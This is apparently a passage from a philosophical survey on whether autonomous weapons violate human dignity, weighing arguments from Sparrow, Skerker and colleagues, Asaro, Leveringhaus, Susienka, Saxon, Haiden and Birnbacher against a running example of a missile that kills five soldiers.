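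The missile in the target-profile version seems to be a weapon of that sort. Its commander could say in advance exactly what would make it strike. Somebody did decide that these men should die, though he decided about a kind of person. So the strong form of the argument fails for this missile. The argument may be stronger where software directs many weapons at once. Sparrow's later *Robots and Respect Revisited* turns from single weapons to autonomous military operations.

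### Killing by robot as an insult

Sparrow also has a weaker argument, which he can still make if the robot is a tool. Even if the commander has a relationship with the five men, it may be one of contempt.

Nagel noticed that convention partly determines what respect requires. He says a punch in the mouth can seem a fitting reply to an insult, because in our culture a punch is an insult as well as an injury. Sparrow's main example is the treatment of the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though the corpse feels nothing, and it is wrong because of the disrespect it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends on convention and may change, but the duty to respect the dead is much more stable. People who burn their dead and neighbours who find burning abhorrent can still agree that everyone should treat the dead with respect.

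Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people has a similar meaning. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea, which he interprets as a belief that such killing treats people like vermin. He can also explain how physically identical deaths could differ morally. If the robot is a tool, he argues, it is part of the means of killing, so the officer's weapon is the whole system and not just the missile it fires. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* defends him on similar grounds. On this reading, the complaint is about what moral agents owe each other, and it holds even if death by robot is no more horrible than death by rifle.

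The example of the corpse shows that an act can wrong an enemy through its meaning alone, even if it causes him no pain and he never learns of it. It is much less clear that launching an autonomous weapon has such a meaning. Soldiers on both sides of a war generally know what it means to mutilate a body, and anyone who does it knows how the other side will take it. No comparable convention has developed around autonomous weapons. Public dislike of them does not prove otherwise, because people can dislike something without regarding it as an insult. Many patients, for example, hate the thought of being awake during an operation, but a surgeon does not insult them by using a local anaesthetic.

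The revulsion may also have little to do with autonomy. In the *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), Sparrow mentions that police had recently killed a man with an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot. He says this disturbed people, although he acknowledges that the robot was not autonomous. If we are offended by robots rather than by autonomy, then using a remote-controlled robot expresses as much contempt as using one that finds its own targets. Using a missile that looks like any other might express none, whatever its software does. The hand-picked and target-profile versions would then be equally insulting, if they were insulting at all.

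Sparrow accepts that conventions can change. People once found submarines and artillery repugnant and later got used to them. If the same happens with autonomous weapons, he says, his argument will no longer hold, though he suspects that outrage at robots killing people is more likely to grow. His objection is unusual for an in-principle one because familiarity could remove it, even though better engineering could not. Governments might therefore seem able to escape a moral objection by ignoring it for long enough, but this is less strange if the wrong is an insult, since words and gestures also stop being insulting once nobody takes them that way.

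### Weapons that are evil in themselves

In a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it cannot make a moral difference. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it.

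Purves and Jenkins later restated this reply with the philosopher Michael Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020). They recall that Nagel objected to attacking an enemy through the lives of his countrymen. An army that avoided all civilian casualties could not be guilty of that. The reply is persuasive about civilians, but it does not address the five soldiers alone on open ground, because a commander who shows great consideration for the nearest village might still insult the men he kills.

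According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow answered that it is a mistake to look only at the civilians a weapon spares. He thinks autonomous weapons are mala in se, or wrong in themselves whatever the purpose or result of using them, because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they target and make war more horrible.

In this rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow rejects two simpler explanations of why some weapons are evil in themselves. The first is that they cannot be used without hitting civilians. But an army can lay anti-personnel mines around a base in a marked and fenced area. And if harm to civilians were the whole explanation, the category would add nothing to the rules of distinction and proportionality. Sparrow finds the second explanation, that these weapons cause too much suffering, more persuasive, but thinks it falters when we consider what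 accepted weapons do to people. In a note, he also qualifies his position. Because few people believe that we should refuse to use a weapon no matter how many lives depend on it, he suggests that using one that is evil in itself will be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

Skerker and colleagues return to the question of suffering. Their examples of means that are evil in themselves are starvation, poison gas, biological weapons, flamethrowers and napalm. All of these are cruel to the people they are used against, but autonomous weapons need not be. A missile that kills five men instantly causes no gratuitous pain, whether a person or a machine selected them.

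Sparrow is right that the amount of suffering does not separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, since a man dying of shrapnel wounds may suffer as much as one who has been gassed. But Nagel's test is whether the weapon does more than it takes to stop a soldier. A dum-dum bullet fails that test, while the missile does the same damage in all three versions of the story. Sparrow's best example of a wrong that involves no suffering is mutilating a corpse, which is not a way of fighting. Jenkins and Purves therefore have the stronger argument here, because Sparrow has not produced a clear case of a weapon that people condemn solely for what its use expresses. There could still be one, but he cannot rely on precedent.

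### The martial contract

Jenkins, Purves and Skerker agree with Sparrow that a machine's inability to acknowledge its target's humanity is a moral problem, but they explain why differently. Their explanation starts from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill and are equally liable to attack, whichever side has the better cause.

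Skerker and colleagues justify the doctrine by starting from people's duty to protect each other's rights. Only institutions such as police forces and armies can protect some rights, like collective security. Everyone must therefore support these institutions when they are just, which includes giving up certain claims against the people who work for them. This is why a police officer who follows proper procedure does not wrong an innocent suspect by arresting him. The duty also applies to institutions in other countries. A tourist, for example, has to obey the local police because they protect the people who live there.

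Soldiers on each side serve an institution that protects their own people. Each soldier gives up the claim not to be directly attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and so permits them to attack him. They give him the same permission in return, which lets him do his own duty. Skerker and colleagues argue that permitting only the just side to attack would be unworkable, because no international authority can say definitively which side that is.

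The claim is that we can best understand soldiers' rights as if they had agreed to this contract, though nobody signs it. Under it, soldiers give up only part of their right to life, because if they gave it up altogether, anyone would be allowed to kill them. An enemy soldier still wrongs them if he kills wantonly or inflicts needless suffering, and so does an ordinary civilian who shoots them while they are following the rules.

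The argument bears on autonomous weapons because it holds that only someone who can have duties can be permitted to do what would otherwise violate a right. Such a person can recognise moral reasons, weigh other people's interests against his own and hold back when he should. To do that he must grasp the value of human life, and Skerker and colleagues think this understanding begins with his own life. People know that they will die, and they have projects they care about and could fail at, so they can see what another person's life means to him. On their view, a machine might follow every rule in the manual, but it could not tell a moral rule from a rule for matching shirts and ties.

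Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers cannot have given a machine permission to attack them, and that a commander who has permission cannot pass it on. They compare him with an accountant who may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm, and with an executive who cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. If this is right, every person an autonomous weapon attacks is an illegitimate target, however accurate the weapon is. A volunteer wounded by such a weapon could reasonably resent the officer who sent it, though he would have no grounds to resent an enemy rifleman who wounded him.

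This account deals well with the gunner who fires at muzzle flashes in the dark. He could consider his target but doesn't, which was a problem for the view that machine killing treats people as objects. On the contract view, his ability matters even when he doesn't use it, because it determines who received the permission. If I let my doctor examine me, she doesn't violate my rights by being distracted while she does it, but a stranger who examined me with great care would.

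Under this requirement, Skerker and colleagues say, an enemy would also wrong soldiers by sending trained dogs, children or sociopaths to kill them. That is easy enough to accept for dogs and children, but it is awkward for sociopaths, because an army of any size probably includes some men who feel nothing for other people. If one of them had been at the screen in the hand-picked version, the requirement implies that he would have violated the five soldiers' rights, even though he followed the rules and nobody could have told the difference.

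### Does the commander hand anything over?

A reviewer raised a dilemma for Skerker and colleagues. If the weapon is simple, the commander is only using it to kill and has delegated nothing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give it permission to target them after all.

They grant the point about simple weapons but maintain that their argument applies to sophisticated ones. Soldiers who break the rules of war may have got the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a camera for a gun. They may also judge correctly but react too slowly or miss, or know the facts and still make a bad moral judgement. A machine with no moral understanding could do better than people overall by making fewer mistakes of fact and execution. So it could be good enough to take over choosing targets and still be unable to hold permission to do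 it.

That reply shows that such a machine is possible, but not that a commander who uses one has transferred his permission. The accountant, for example, may not send her client's papers to another firm, but she may normally run the figures through tax software, even though software cannot have duties. She is using the software to do what she was permitted to do, not transferring her permission to it. Skerker and colleagues have to show that an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm than like the software. Its lack of moral understanding cannot show this, because the software lacks it too.

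Another part of their paper complicates this. To the suggestion that a weapon's designers are responsible for the people it kills, they reply that soldiers have no reciprocal relationship with designers. If soldiers did, they argue, the enemy could permissibly kill an elderly engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years earlier. They say soldiers' relationship is with the people who decide to use the weapon. In the target-profile version that is the commander, who understands the value of human life as well as anyone. They insist that he does not count as targeting the men whom a sophisticated weapon attacks. But they exempt simple weapons, so under the contract the five soldiers have no complaint about a missile that only matches a profile.

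### Conscripts and unjust states

Suppose the weapon is sophisticated enough for the argument to apply, and the five soldiers are conscripts. Skerker and colleagues explicitly limit their account to volunteers. This is a large omission, since conscripts have fought in many of the wars people worry about. Their own reasoning could partly fill it, because they hold that soldiers give up their claims ultimately because of a duty to support just institutions, and that duty does not depend on having enlisted.

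If the duty covers conscripts, the five men are in the same position as volunteers. If it doesn't, they never gave anyone permission to attack them, and the soldier at the screen wrongs them as much as the commander does. Either way, being conscripts gives them no special complaint about the machine. Nagel's approach handles conscripts more easily. He discusses one who drives a tank towards you with "nothing but love in his heart", and says you may fire because he is dangerous, whatever he has chosen or deserves.

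The contract also holds only between soldiers of basically just states, meaning states that largely respect the rights of the people who live in them. Nobody owes support to the army of a brutal dictatorship. If the commander serves one, then on this account the five soldiers have not given his side permission to attack them, whether with a rifle or an autonomous weapon. So in many wars the contract cannot explain what is special about autonomous weapons.

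### Civilians

Civilians give up less than soldiers do. Skerker and colleagues argue that civilians keep their claim against direct attack but accept some risk of dying as a side effect of attacks on military targets, because they want their own army to be able to protect them. On this account, civilians accept that risk only from people who will weigh their lives with proper reluctance. Skerker and colleagues therefore say that a machine and an officer do different things even if both calculate that an attack may kill three bystanders and both go ahead.

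But they explain proportionality by what civilians have reason to want, which is an army that can protect them and as few deaths as possible. Civilians might therefore prefer a machine that killed one bystander to a reluctant officer who killed three. An army could also use the machine and keep the officer's reluctance, if the officer judged how many civilian deaths the attack could justify and the machine only found the soldiers.

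Sparrow warns against appealing to such preferences. Some writers have claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the far more destructive Pakistani army operations. He replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. This is a good reason not to treat the preference as permission, but it is also a problem for the martial contract, in which civilians accept the risk of being killed only because the alternative is to have no protection.

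### If soldiers are not moral equals

Many philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants. The best known is Jeff McMahan, who argues, in Commonweal's summary, that orthodox just-war theory is too permissive. In his view, people who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill people who are justly defending themselves, just as a bank robber may not shoot a guard who draws a gun on him. He holds that people are liable to attack if they are responsible for an unjust threat.

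On that view, the contract does not affect whether killing the five soldiers is permissible. If they are invading a neighbour, they are liable to attack because of what they are doing, and the defenders do not need their permission. If they are defending their own country, killing them is wrong in all three versions. A critic like McMahan could still object to autonomous weapons, but would need another reason.

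Skerker and colleagues do not expect to persuade such critics. They say they aim to explain why many people find killing by machines grotesque. On their account, soldiers, and perhaps the public, think of soldiering as a contest between equals and would react this way even if the doctrine were false. This is plausible for soldiers, but explaining why people believe such killing is wrong does not show that it is wrong. If the doctrine is false, the explanation suggests that their reaction rests on a mistake.

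### Two armies that agree

Suppose two countries openly agree that each may use autonomous weapons against the other's troops, and the soldiers on both sides know and accept this. Sparrow's argument about contempt would probably no longer apply. If both sides treat these weapons as an ordinary way to fight, using one does not imply that the enemy is vermin, any more than a boxer insults his opponent by hitting him. Outsiders might still be appalled, but the five soldiers would have no grounds to feel insulted.

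Skerker and colleagues would have to say that the agreement between the two armies fails. On their account, giving a right to a machine is a kind of category mistake, like giving one to a toaster. But the armies need not give the machines any rights. If my neighbour allows me to cut her grass, she can also allow me to send a robot mower to do it, and I still hold the permission, not the mower. In the same way, soldiers could allow enemy commanders to attack them with autonomous weapons.

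The armies might even have good reason to agree, if the weapons ended wars with fewer deaths on both sides. Skerker and colleagues derive the other rules of war from how they benefit both sides, so they cannot easily dismiss a rule that would do the same. They could say that some rights are too important for anyone to give up, just as many people think no one can sell themselves into slavery. But then the objection would depend on a dignity that no agreement can set aside, and the contract would no longer explain the objection.

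### Which argument holds up better

Sparrow's argument about contempt is more convincing than the martial contract, largely because it requires fewer assumptions. It does not require combatants to be moral equals, it covers conscripts as easily as volunteers, and it works even if the weapon is merely a tool. The contract would give the five soldiers a stronger complaint, the violation of a right, but only if the weapon were too independent to be a tool and too limited to be a moral agent. The missile in the story is not such a weapon, and even if engineers built one, soldiers could permit enemy commanders to use it.

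The part of Sparrow's argument that survives is modest. If soldiers and the public do share an understanding that sending a machine to find and kill people is degrading, a commander who does it anyway insults the enemy, and that is a reason not to do it. How strong a reason it is remains a separate question. An army can respect its enemy's dead without giving up much, but if it gave up a weapon that spared lives, people would die to avoid the insult.

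## The view that only a moral agent may decide to kill

If two armies agreed to send autonomous weapons against each other, neither could complain of an insult or a broken contract. Many people would still object, because a weapon like the missile that found the five soldiers cannot understand what it is to kill someone. On this view, the killing is wrong because the weapon lacks that understanding, and the victims' consent cannot make up for that.

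Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what AI lacks. Some say it is deliberation, and others say it is a proper motive, the power to relent, or the ability to bear having killed someone. Each answer would imply a different requirement for a real attack, and human soldiers often fail to meet these requirements too.

### A human decision for every death

Heyns took up a claim from Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may hand over the decision to kill. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wants a treaty to forbid any use of force that takes lives without an "informed and considered human decision" about those lives. The United States Air Force divides an attack into six steps: finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Asaro insists on direct human control over targeting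 and engaging.

Part of Asaro's case is legal. The laws of war were written on the assumption that the people who apply them can interpret them. Under ICRC guidance, for instance, civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting only if their actions are likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Someone applying these tests to a man with a rifle has to work out whether he is helping an army or guarding his family. Asaro contrasts such rules with those of chess, which take far less judgement to apply.

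Taken alone, this objection is contingent, and it does not apply to five uniformed soldiers on open ground, whose status is obvious. Asaro recognises this limitation and, like Heyns after him, separates what machines can do from what they should do. He warns that unless we can show in principle that machines should not decide to kill, we can only wait and see what clever programmers achieve.

For his argument in principle, he compares killing with justice. He understands due process as the right to question the rules and how officials apply them to you, and to appeal to human understanding. Judges and juries make mistakes, but he thinks no program could acceptably replace them, however well it performed, because human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice.

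This is plausible for courts. If a flawless program convicted a defendant, he could still complain that nobody had heard him. But the five soldiers get no hearing in any version of the story. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, makes a similar point against a later talk by Asaro, who held that people who lose their lives deserve a valid reason for it. The laws of war do not require a soldier to give his enemy a reason, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack seldom learn how anyone reached the decision. Saxon also notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not count murder in itself as an outrage upon personal dignity, a crime that concerns humiliation and degradation. He concludes that how and why we are treated matters, not who or what treats us.

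Asaro can reply that he is asking the attacker to deliberate, not to explain the decision. The law does require deliberation, and its drafters clearly had human attackers in mind. But traffic law also assumed a human driver for most of its history, and that was not in itself an argument against self-driving cars.

Asaro also asks how, without human judgement, we could ensure that killing is not arbitrary. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, answers that a process which reliably picks out lawful targets must be responding to legally relevant features, so it cannot be arbitrary. This reply succeeds if "arbitrary" means baseless, but not if it means that no person considered the case. In that second sense, however, calling the killing arbitrary only repeats the original complaint.

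Asaro's principle would require the person deciding to have enough time, training and information, and to be answerable for the result. He says that a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve each target in a stream may be no better than an automaton. In the approved-list version, his requirements help us tell whether the person approving the list made a real decision or merely signed it. The target-profile version does not meet them, because the commander made no decision about these five people.

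Many soldiers also fail this requirement, including the gunner who fires at muzzle flashes. Asaro replies that we make allowances for people under stress, but that these allowances do not set the standard, and that our ability to reduce people to the level of machines is no reason to lower it. This reply does not cover a gun crew who calmly shell an occupied trench. Here Asaro faces the same difficulty as Koch, because a requirement to consider each person would condemn much lawful warfare, while the commander would meet a weaker one.

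Asaro also means his principle to cover policing, border control and the guarding of prisoners, where the comparison with due process works better. Police may shoot someone only because of what he is doing, so a suspect can talk to the officer, drop a knife or explain that the object in his hand is a phone. Even without a hearing, he has some chance to affect how the officer applies the rule to him.

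### Killing for the right reasons

We think less of a man's visit to his aunt in hospital if he goes because he wants to inherit her house, even though he does exactly what a loving nephew would do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply this thought to killing. They doubt that anyone can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a robot to follow. They also argue that even if a robot's decisions always matched those of a good person, it would not make them for the right reasons, because acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, which a machine does not have. A weapon programmed to spare civilians would not be acting out of regard for their lives.

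Their main example is a sociopath who wants to be a soldier. He will follow every rule, but moral considerations do not move him. They argue that if we would be uneasy about sending him to fight even when we were certain he would follow the rules, we should be uneasy about sending a machine. Zając thinks the example is misleading because we could never be certain in real life, and our unease reflects the risk that such a man will one day do something horrible. He adds that if we would tell the sociopath to keep doing the same things but feel differently about them, our complaint is about his character, not his actions.

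Purves and colleagues accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, but they think a policy of recruiting them in large numbers is different, and buying autonomous weapons is also a policy. They are right that people need a better justification for what they choose than for what they cannot avoid. But this does not explain why the policy would be wrong if all the sociopaths behaved impeccably.

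A simpler reply is that a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred, revenge or enjoyment of killing. Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, concede that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome machines. They turned to the martial contract partly because it does not depend on why soldiers actually fire.

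The argument depends largely on whether soldiers must have good motives or only avoid bad ones. A machine can always avoid bad motives. If good motives are required, the soldier at the screen may fire only because he believes, say, that his country is defending itself and that these men's deaths are necessary. Zając thinks few soldiers would meet this requirement. People join armies for adventure, a living, comradeship, family tradition or a fascination with violence, and a strict standard would bar most of them from fighting, even in a just war.

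He moves too quickly here, since a soldier's reasons for enlisting are not his reasons for shooting. Someone who joined for the pay may still shoot because the enemy is about to kill his friends. But fear, habit and obedience must account for many of the shots in any battle, and we do not usually say that these shots wrong the people they hit. Zając also observes that motives matter more in the decision to go to war, because they affect what happens next. A real humanitarian intervention soon looks different from a show of force presented as one. By contrast, a sniper who shoots a war criminal to save a civilian does the same thing whether he acts from mercy or cruelty.

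The argument also has the odd implication that a mine able to recognise and spare civilians faces an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, since only the first selects whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept this. They hold that a weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against it but can be outweighed by other considerations, such as the number of civilians it spares. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to see what more a soldier loses when the selective mine kills him than when an ordinary mine does so without any selection.

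The commander launched the missile for some purpose, good or bad, and if motives matter, his seem the obvious ones to judge. The argument against the target-profile version works only if a second set of good reasons is required closer to the deaths, and Purves and colleagues' examples do not show why one set is not enough.

### The soldier who holds his fire

Soldiers sometimes refuse to kill people they are allowed to kill. Saxon gives several cases. In December 1862 Confederate troops repelled a Union attack at Fredericksburg but did not counter-attack, although the Union divisions were weak and exposed. A Confederate officer later explained that the troops had no appetite for more bloodshed. In 1871 a Prussian officer outside Paris had orders to shoot at an angry crowd as a last resort, but he chose to go out and hit people with the flat of his sabre instead.

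In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) makes what he calls the Argument from Human Agency. By human agency he means the ability to refuse an order, which an autonomous weapon would not do unless somebody had programmed it to. Once the weapon has picked out a man who fits its profile, it will attack him, even if nobody could have predicted which man it would be. When armies remove people from the point where force is delivered, they make it impossible to revise a decision to kill.

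Leveringhaus does not claim that anyone owes the five soldiers their lives. He says that morality includes more than rights. An attacker may be permitted to kill someone and still do better not to, and pity or mercy can lead the attacker to see this. Because the argument does not rest on the target's dignity, Leveringhaus also allows that other gains could outweigh it. If autonomous weapons saved enough lives, armies could be justified in using them, but their advocates would have to show that the gains were large.

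Zając considers the loss of mercy the only dignity objection that is both valid and distinct from other arguments, but he argues that it carries little weight. By mercy he means sparing an enemy whom one may lawfully kill, and he points out that someone else usually bears the consequences. When the Confederates were leaving Richmond, General Grant saw their troops escaping over a bridge and could not bring himself to turn his artillery on them. He expected to capture them soon. For the next week the same troops fought his men desperately, and he worried that they would get away and become guerrillas.

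Grant at least knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his own soldiers at risk, while a private lacks both that knowledge and that authority. Zając concludes that when low-ranking soldiers spare enemies who are still fighting, they probably do more harm than good on average, as long as their side is pursuing a worthy goal. If the goal is not worthy, he says, they should not be fighting at all.

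But soldiers do fight in unjust wars. On the usual view, at most one side in a war is just, and sometimes neither is. A soldier in an aggressor's army who lets a defender go does something good, even though he should not be there. Zając grants that weapons that never refuse a legal order would remove one obstacle to unjust wars and could help authoritarian rulers. He classifies this as a worry about consequences rather than dignity, which seems correct. But it still means that the power to refuse is more valuable than his calculation suggests.

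Child soldiers are the hardest case for Zając. He takes an example from Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village where the Taliban were active when a child of about six came out to spot for the enemy. The soldiers could kill the child, or abandon their mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They never treated killing the child as an option. Zając replies that an army could instruct its weapons to hold fire in such cases, perhaps by excluding anyone below a certain height, and could capture more people if it had no soldiers in danger.

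This is a reasonable reply about children, because everyone can see in advance that they should be spared. An army that relied on written rules could still show mercy to kinds of people, but it would lose the ability to spare a particular man because of something about him that nobody had foreseen.

That sort of mercy is possible only if someone can call off the attack and can see enough to have a reason to. Ordinary warfare often meets neither condition. Leveringhaus recalls that in NATO's war over Kosovo, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at the coordinates they had received and never saw who was there. He replies that each pilot still had to decide whether to push the button. But the commander in the target-profile version also had to decide whether to launch, though earlier and with less idea of who would die. A video link and an abort command would remove most of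 that difference if someone was actually watching the video. Leveringhaus accepts part of this, saying his argument may show that many established weapons are worse than people assume.

The five soldiers may still have a more limited complaint. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but he might reasonably object if the state abolished every office that could grant one. Soldiers under fire have never had such an office to rely on, so they would be asking for a new protection. The complaint is much stronger in policing, because an officer who holds his fire is usually doing his duty rather than showing mercy.

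### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions affecting people's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, would be unjust if made by a non-human, even if human experts agreed that they were right. In her view, respect for dignity requires a moral agent to own such a decision, which she calls bearing its moral weight. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between the respect we owe people simply as persons and the esteem they earn by what they do. She also thinks it important that whoever decides shares our vulnerability. She doesn't think it is enough for someone to be accountable for mistakes, because even a decision without mistakes may have no moral agent who owns it.

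This view captures something that the other arguments miss. A doctor who has to tell a family that she is stopping treatment knows that she and the people she loves will die too. The family may not want to hear the same correct decision from a screen. Skerker and colleagues describe something similar in war. A person who understands what he is doing when he kills can suffer over it. He may need a quiet moment afterwards, or feel regret even though he did nothing wrong. He doesn't have to be nearby or know anything about the life of the person he killed. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine can still grapple with what he has done, knowing that his own people are also vulnerable to attack.

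How demanding this is depends on what bearing the weight means. If it means feeling something, many soldiers will fail to do it. Skerker and colleagues admit that experienced soldiers may kill without much emotion, and Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots over Kosovo had the value of human life at the front of their minds. Zając adds that a rule about soldiers' thoughts and feelings as they fire would be useless for judging them, because we cannot inspect these. In his view, enemies have a right to certain treatment but no right that we think of them in a certain way.

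Owning a decision could instead mean accepting it as one's own act and being prepared to answer for it. Soldiers can do that whatever they feel, but so can the commander in the target-profile version. He could find out afterwards that five men died, say "I killed them" and explain why. On this reading, a commander who did so would respect the dead more than a soldier in the hand-picked version who insisted he had only followed procedure. Susienka's argument would then give armies more reason to change how commanders behave than to give up the weapon.

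A commander doesn't own a decision to kill merely by saying that he does. If he launches one missile into a small area, he can think about the people it may kill. If he released hundreds over a wide region for a month, it would be hard to take seriously his claim to own the decision behind each death. The same is true of generals who order long bombardments, but autonomous weapons could put a junior officer in that position.

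The requirement of shared vulnerability can also be read in two ways. If the person deciding must be in danger, drone pilots fail the requirement, just as machines do. If the person only has to be mortal, every human being qualifies, including one who approves a target list without reading it. Susienka can answer that vulnerability is necessary but not sufficient for owning the decision. She would then need to say how much thought owning it requires, as Asaro tries to do with his conditions about time, training and information.

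Susienka also appeals to our responsibility for one another and for our communities, and worries that outsourcing hard decisions means giving up on becoming better at them. These reasons apply more directly to policing than to war. A police officer belongs to the same community as the people he may have to shoot, and acts in their name as well as everyone else's. Enemy soldiers have no such tie to each other. Zając answers Heyns's similar worry about improvement by saying that an army could use machines while they did better than its soldiers, and return to soldiers if the soldiers ever became better. That plan makes less sense if people improve their moral judgement only by making such decisions themselves.

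### What the living give up

Saxon's central argument is that the harm from autonomous weapons falls on the living, who hand over to machines their right and responsibility to think about complex questions of value. He denies that the weapons as such violate the dignity of the people they kill. Heyns had made a similar claim about harm to those who use the weapons, but Saxon adds an account of how that harm happens.

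As weapons and communications get faster, people have less time to react and so less reason to be involved. Saxon says sound judgement comes from reflecting on important experiences, one's own and other people's. Soldiers whose machines do the fighting will have fewer such experiences to learn from. They will also find it harder to use whatever judgement they still have, because the machines will have acted by the time they notice a change. Saxon regards the opportunity to reason as a human need, so he counts these losses as violations of dignity.

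Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, also hold that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who inflict it as well as its targets. They add that it worsens two familiar dangers: the comfort of having authorisation and the dulling effect of routine.

Saxon's argument does not depend on the five soldiers being wronged, so it need not explain how a painless and lawful death wrongs them. It requires that people in an army keep making enough of the important decisions, slowly enough, to remain good at them. Launching a single missile can meet that requirement, since the commander may have spent a day deciding whether to do it. A force whose weapons fought each other in seconds while officers read the results would not meet it. Many human armies have not met it either, since a private trained to fire on command gets little practice in moral reflection.

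In reply to such claims, Haiden (2025) argues in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* that people still decide to launch the weapon, and that generals far from the battlefield can be moral agents today. The point about generals is true, but junior officers would no longer make the smaller decisions that would have taught them to be good generals.

It is harder to say whether losing this practice offends against dignity or is only a misfortune. People who stop doing sums in their heads lose a skill, but we don't usually think calculators degrade them. Saxon has to argue that decisions about killing are different because taking responsibility for them is part of being a moral person. That seems right when such decisions arise, but it is less clear that a person is better off for having made many of them. Some soldiers suffer for years over people they killed, and sparing them this is not obviously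 an insult. Saxon's argument is strongest as a warning about what would happen to a profession or a country if nobody in it had to think about killing any more. That risk depends on how quickly and widely armies use the weapons, so it gives little reason to object to the commander's one missile.

### If the machine were conscious

All of these arguments fault present weapons for lacking something, so they might not apply to a machine that had it. Haiden thinks critics have misdescribed their objection. They call autonomous weapons mindless, but he asks us to imagine one that deliberates at length about how to preserve life, risks its own destruction to avoid killing, and kills only to protect people. If Heyns would still object to this weapon, the problem can't be that it doesn't think. Haiden suggests that the real objection is to non-conscious things killing conscious ones. A machine without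 subjective experience cannot feel the weight of its decision or see its target as someone with his own point of view.

Haiden does not think this complaint succeeds. The most promising defence he finds is that using such a machine signals disrespect, much as a newspaper slights a pianist by sending a critic with no feeling for music, even if she does her job conscientiously. Haiden accepts this but replies that signals are open to interpretation, since the pianist might be grateful for a review by someone whom many people read. He concludes that killing by a non-conscious machine does not necessarily violate dignity, and that we first have to settle which acts express the respect we owe to conscious beings.

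The pianist example is weaker than Haiden allows. A review is supposed to express appreciation or the lack of it, so a critic who cannot appreciate music is unfit to write one. An attack on enemy soldiers has no such purpose. Anyone who thinks an attack also requires appreciating the people targeted must first show that soldiers owe their enemies this appreciation.

Critics want a moral agent to make the decision to kill, so a machine that was merely conscious would not satisfy them. Dogs are conscious, but the objection still applies to sending trained dogs to kill soldiers, because a dog does not understand what it means to end a life. Few philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral agency, though they disagree about whether it is necessary.

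If engineers built a machine that was conscious, understood moral reasons and could act on them, the argument about right reasons would no longer apply, though the machine could also act for wrong reasons. Leveringhaus's argument would still apply unless the machine could also refuse to fire, and an army might make sure that it could not. Under the martial contract, such a machine could in principle receive permission to kill, though Skerker and colleagues doubt that one will ever exist.

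Susienka's requirement would be harder to meet, because a conscious and wise machine with a hundred copies of itself in storage might still not share our vulnerability. Asaro's principle requires a human decision whatever the machine is like. If he means this literally, it would also exclude a thoughtful alien, and he would have to explain what being human adds to good judgement. Saxon's objection would hardly change, since people would give up their own judgement whether they handed the decision to a clever machine or a conscious one.

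A machine that understood moral reasons and had experiences of its own would presumably have dignity too. An army could not treat it as equipment, and if it could refuse orders, it would be a subordinate rather than a weapon. The army would also have to ask whether it may send the machine to fight, since a moral agent built for war, like a conscript, has not volunteered.

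## The sceptical view that dignity does not single out these weapons

Philosophers who object to autonomous weapons disagree about what goes wrong when a commander's missile uses a target profile to select and strike five soldiers, but they agree that something does, and that it would not if a soldier had aimed the same missile by hand. Sceptics doubt this for two independent reasons. Some think that "dignity" is too vague, or that people have stretched it too far, to settle a dispute about weapons. Others accept the word but think that whatever offends against dignity in the target-profile case also happens in ordinary warfare.

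### A word that suits everyone

Diplomats have relied on the concept of human dignity since 1948, when it appeared in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, attributes the concept's success to the fact that it allows different interpretations and does not rest on any one metaphysical theory, so even fierce opponents can endorse it together. This openness is useful in the preamble to a treaty but less useful for deciding whether a particular missile violates dignity, because the different interpretations may give different answers.

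When scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its weapons research, the university's president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Amanda Sharkey points out that it was unclear what else he had ruled out. He might have meant all military research, any use of AI to replace human control, or only weapons that break the laws of war.

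According to Zając's summary, Birnbacher objects to three "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity". People apply it to things other than individual human beings, such as the human species. They call every immoral act a violation of dignity. They also use the word to express disgust or to end a conversation, as if it were an argument. Sharkey finds the complaint about the species contentious, since each decision to let a machine kill might offend the dignity of the person it kills. The other two complaints are harder to answer. Lim likewise warns in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

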